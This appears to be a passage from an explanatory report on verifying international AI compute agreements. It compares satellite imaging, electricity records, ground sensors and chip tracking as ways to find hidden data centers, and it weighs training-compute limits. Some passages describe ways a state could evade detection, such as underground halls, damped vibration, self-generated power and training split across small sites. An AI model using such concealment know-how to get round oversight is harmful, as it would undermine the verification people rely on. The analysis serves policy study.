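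Change detection could shorten the list. If builders added 30,000 large buildings a year to the assumed million, checking only the new ones at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms a year. But a search limited to new roofs would have missed Colossus 1, which was installed in an old factory.

### What each method needs from the inspected state

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published plans for verifying AI agreements. Two contain no measure for finding hidden sites, and the other six all include satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual and infrared satellites as one method.

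| Method | Plans that include it | What the inspected state must allow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, visual and infrared | 6 of 8 | Nothing | Small sites look ordinary |
| Aircraft and drones | 5 of 8 | Flights through its airspace | They also show only the outside of a building |
| Electricity records | 5 of 8 | Cooperation from its utilities | Many other customers use power around the clock |
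| Ground sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | 1 of 8 | Access close to the site | They can confirm a suspicion but can't search a country |

Satellite imaging is the only one of these methods that works without the target's help, which explains much of its appeal. Infrared images add evidence of whether equipment is running, as the thermal images from Memphis did, but a warm chiller looks the same on a hospital as on a data center. The Federation of American Scientists presents satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring agreements.

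Electricity records are probably a stronger filter than satellite images, if a state shares them. A data center draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The United States uses about 470 GW on average, so at most 47,000 customers could each draw 10 MW around the clock, compared with a million large roofs. The real number must be far smaller, because other customers use electricity too. For 1 MW loads the limit rises to 470,000, so electricity records become less useful at about the same data-center size as satellite images do.

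Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so that a site missed in one may show up in the other. This holds for correct detections, but the false alarms probably overlap. A hospital or a cold store has both large chillers and a steady load, and a bitcoin mine matches a data center on every criterion. Multiplying the two low false-alarm rates together would therefore understate the false-alarm rate of the combined search.

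The records also miss any site that generates its own power, although its turbines, and sometimes their exhaust, may make the site easier to find from above.

Ground sensors are mainly useful for underground halls, which no camera can see into. They can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so inspectors need a suspected site and a way to get close to it, either with the state's permission or without its knowledge. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator could damp the vibration.

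Five of the eight plans include whistleblower protection, and five include electricity records. A large site needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might report it. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so this source is also less useful for finding them.

### How small is too small to matter?

Whether satellites can find enough undeclared data centers depends on how much compute it takes to break the agreement, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ total operations. A plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵, and separate proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set it at 10²⁷.

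The table shows how long a single site would take to reach each limit, assuming its chips run at a third of their peak 8-bit speed.

| Size of site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 6 months | 5 years | 480 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 18 days | 6 months | 48 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 2 days | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |

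At the highest limit, a secret site just too small for satellites to recognise would need five years to break the rule, so satellites would be a useful safeguard. At the lowest, the same site could break it over a weekend, and a site the size of a hotel's cooling plant could do so in less than three weeks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also calls for monitoring sites with as few as 16 H100s, which would draw about 23 kW, too little to be found from orbit.

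Several sites can also split one training run between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that progress in this kind of distributed training could let sites with around 5,000 chips jointly carry out a large run. Ten sites of 10,000 H100e each could cut the five years to six months, plus any time lost to slower connections. Scher and Thiergart conclude that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring if the state is well-resourced.

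MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret. This more optimistic conclusion is about the methods combined, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that satellites alone miss small sites.

### What traces remain, and when hiding gets expensive

A hidden data center still needs power and a way to release heat, and in most cases it has to be built. Crusoe's first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, long enough for 16 to 32 free Sentinel-2 images at one cloud-free image every 15 to 30 days. A 2,000-square-metre roof covers only 20 Sentinel-2 pixels, so the images would show that something new had appeared but not what it was. Putting the hall underground hides the roof but leaves an excavation, and the heat still has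 to come out somewhere.

A large power supply is the hardest sign of a data center to explain as something else. Colossus 1 began with an 8 MW substation already at the old factory. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 8 MW would run about 7,000 H100e of B200 chips, so an ordinary factory's supply is nearly enough for a site at the limit of detection. A site of 100,000 H100e would need over 110 MW in total, which usually requires new transformers and probably a new substation. The site would also need about as much cooling as one Abilene hall.

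Koopmanschap and Barten also find detection difficult in the same range. They consider sites of 10,000 H100e and above mostly detectable if no one deliberately conceals them. With concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they say hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain and say intelligence agencies may be able to do more than open research shows.

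Concealing the largest projects would mean hiding power plants. Epoch AI estimates that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. Plants above 3 GW have historically taken around five years to build, although Epoch AI expects government backing to change that considerably.

### Is hiding hard, or does detection fail first?

Epoch AI argues that it's hard to hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an AI agreement is most likely to fail first at finding hidden capacity, rather than at controlling newly made chips or preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor. Both arguments can be right, because Epoch AI is describing sites of hundreds of megawatts, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for a violation to fall as algorithms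 improve.

Sources disagree more on what a search can rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten use chip records to estimate how large a hidden site could be. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is also traceable, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). If the same share of the 32 million H100e in September 2026 were unaccounted for, that would be about 1.6 million H100e.

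A million H100e is as much as the whole Stargate campus in Abilene, so chip records alone can't rule out a hidden campus of that size. Satellites very probably can, because it would need eight halls and 1.2 GW. If the chips were spread over a hundred 10 MW sites instead, the records would be more useful than the images. Epoch AI's located share of 46 percent doesn't help distinguish these cases, since ordinary small sites could account for most of the rest.

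Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than searching for secret data centers, though they would do some of both. They reason that training can be distributed, covert sites are hard to find, chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could start by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip then went to a monitored site, a search for hidden ones would be necessary only once, when the agreement began.

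The main uncertainty is how much that first search would miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China cooperate to find all existing chips. They find most of them in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The scenario's creators estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent of the chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the September stock would be about 480,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Fairwater's first data center.

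The 98.5 percent figure seems ambitious, because the publicly alleged smuggling cases that Epoch AI counted already came to about 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. In the scenario, however, the Chinese government is helping with the search and could question dealers and buyers whom foreign investigators can't reach.
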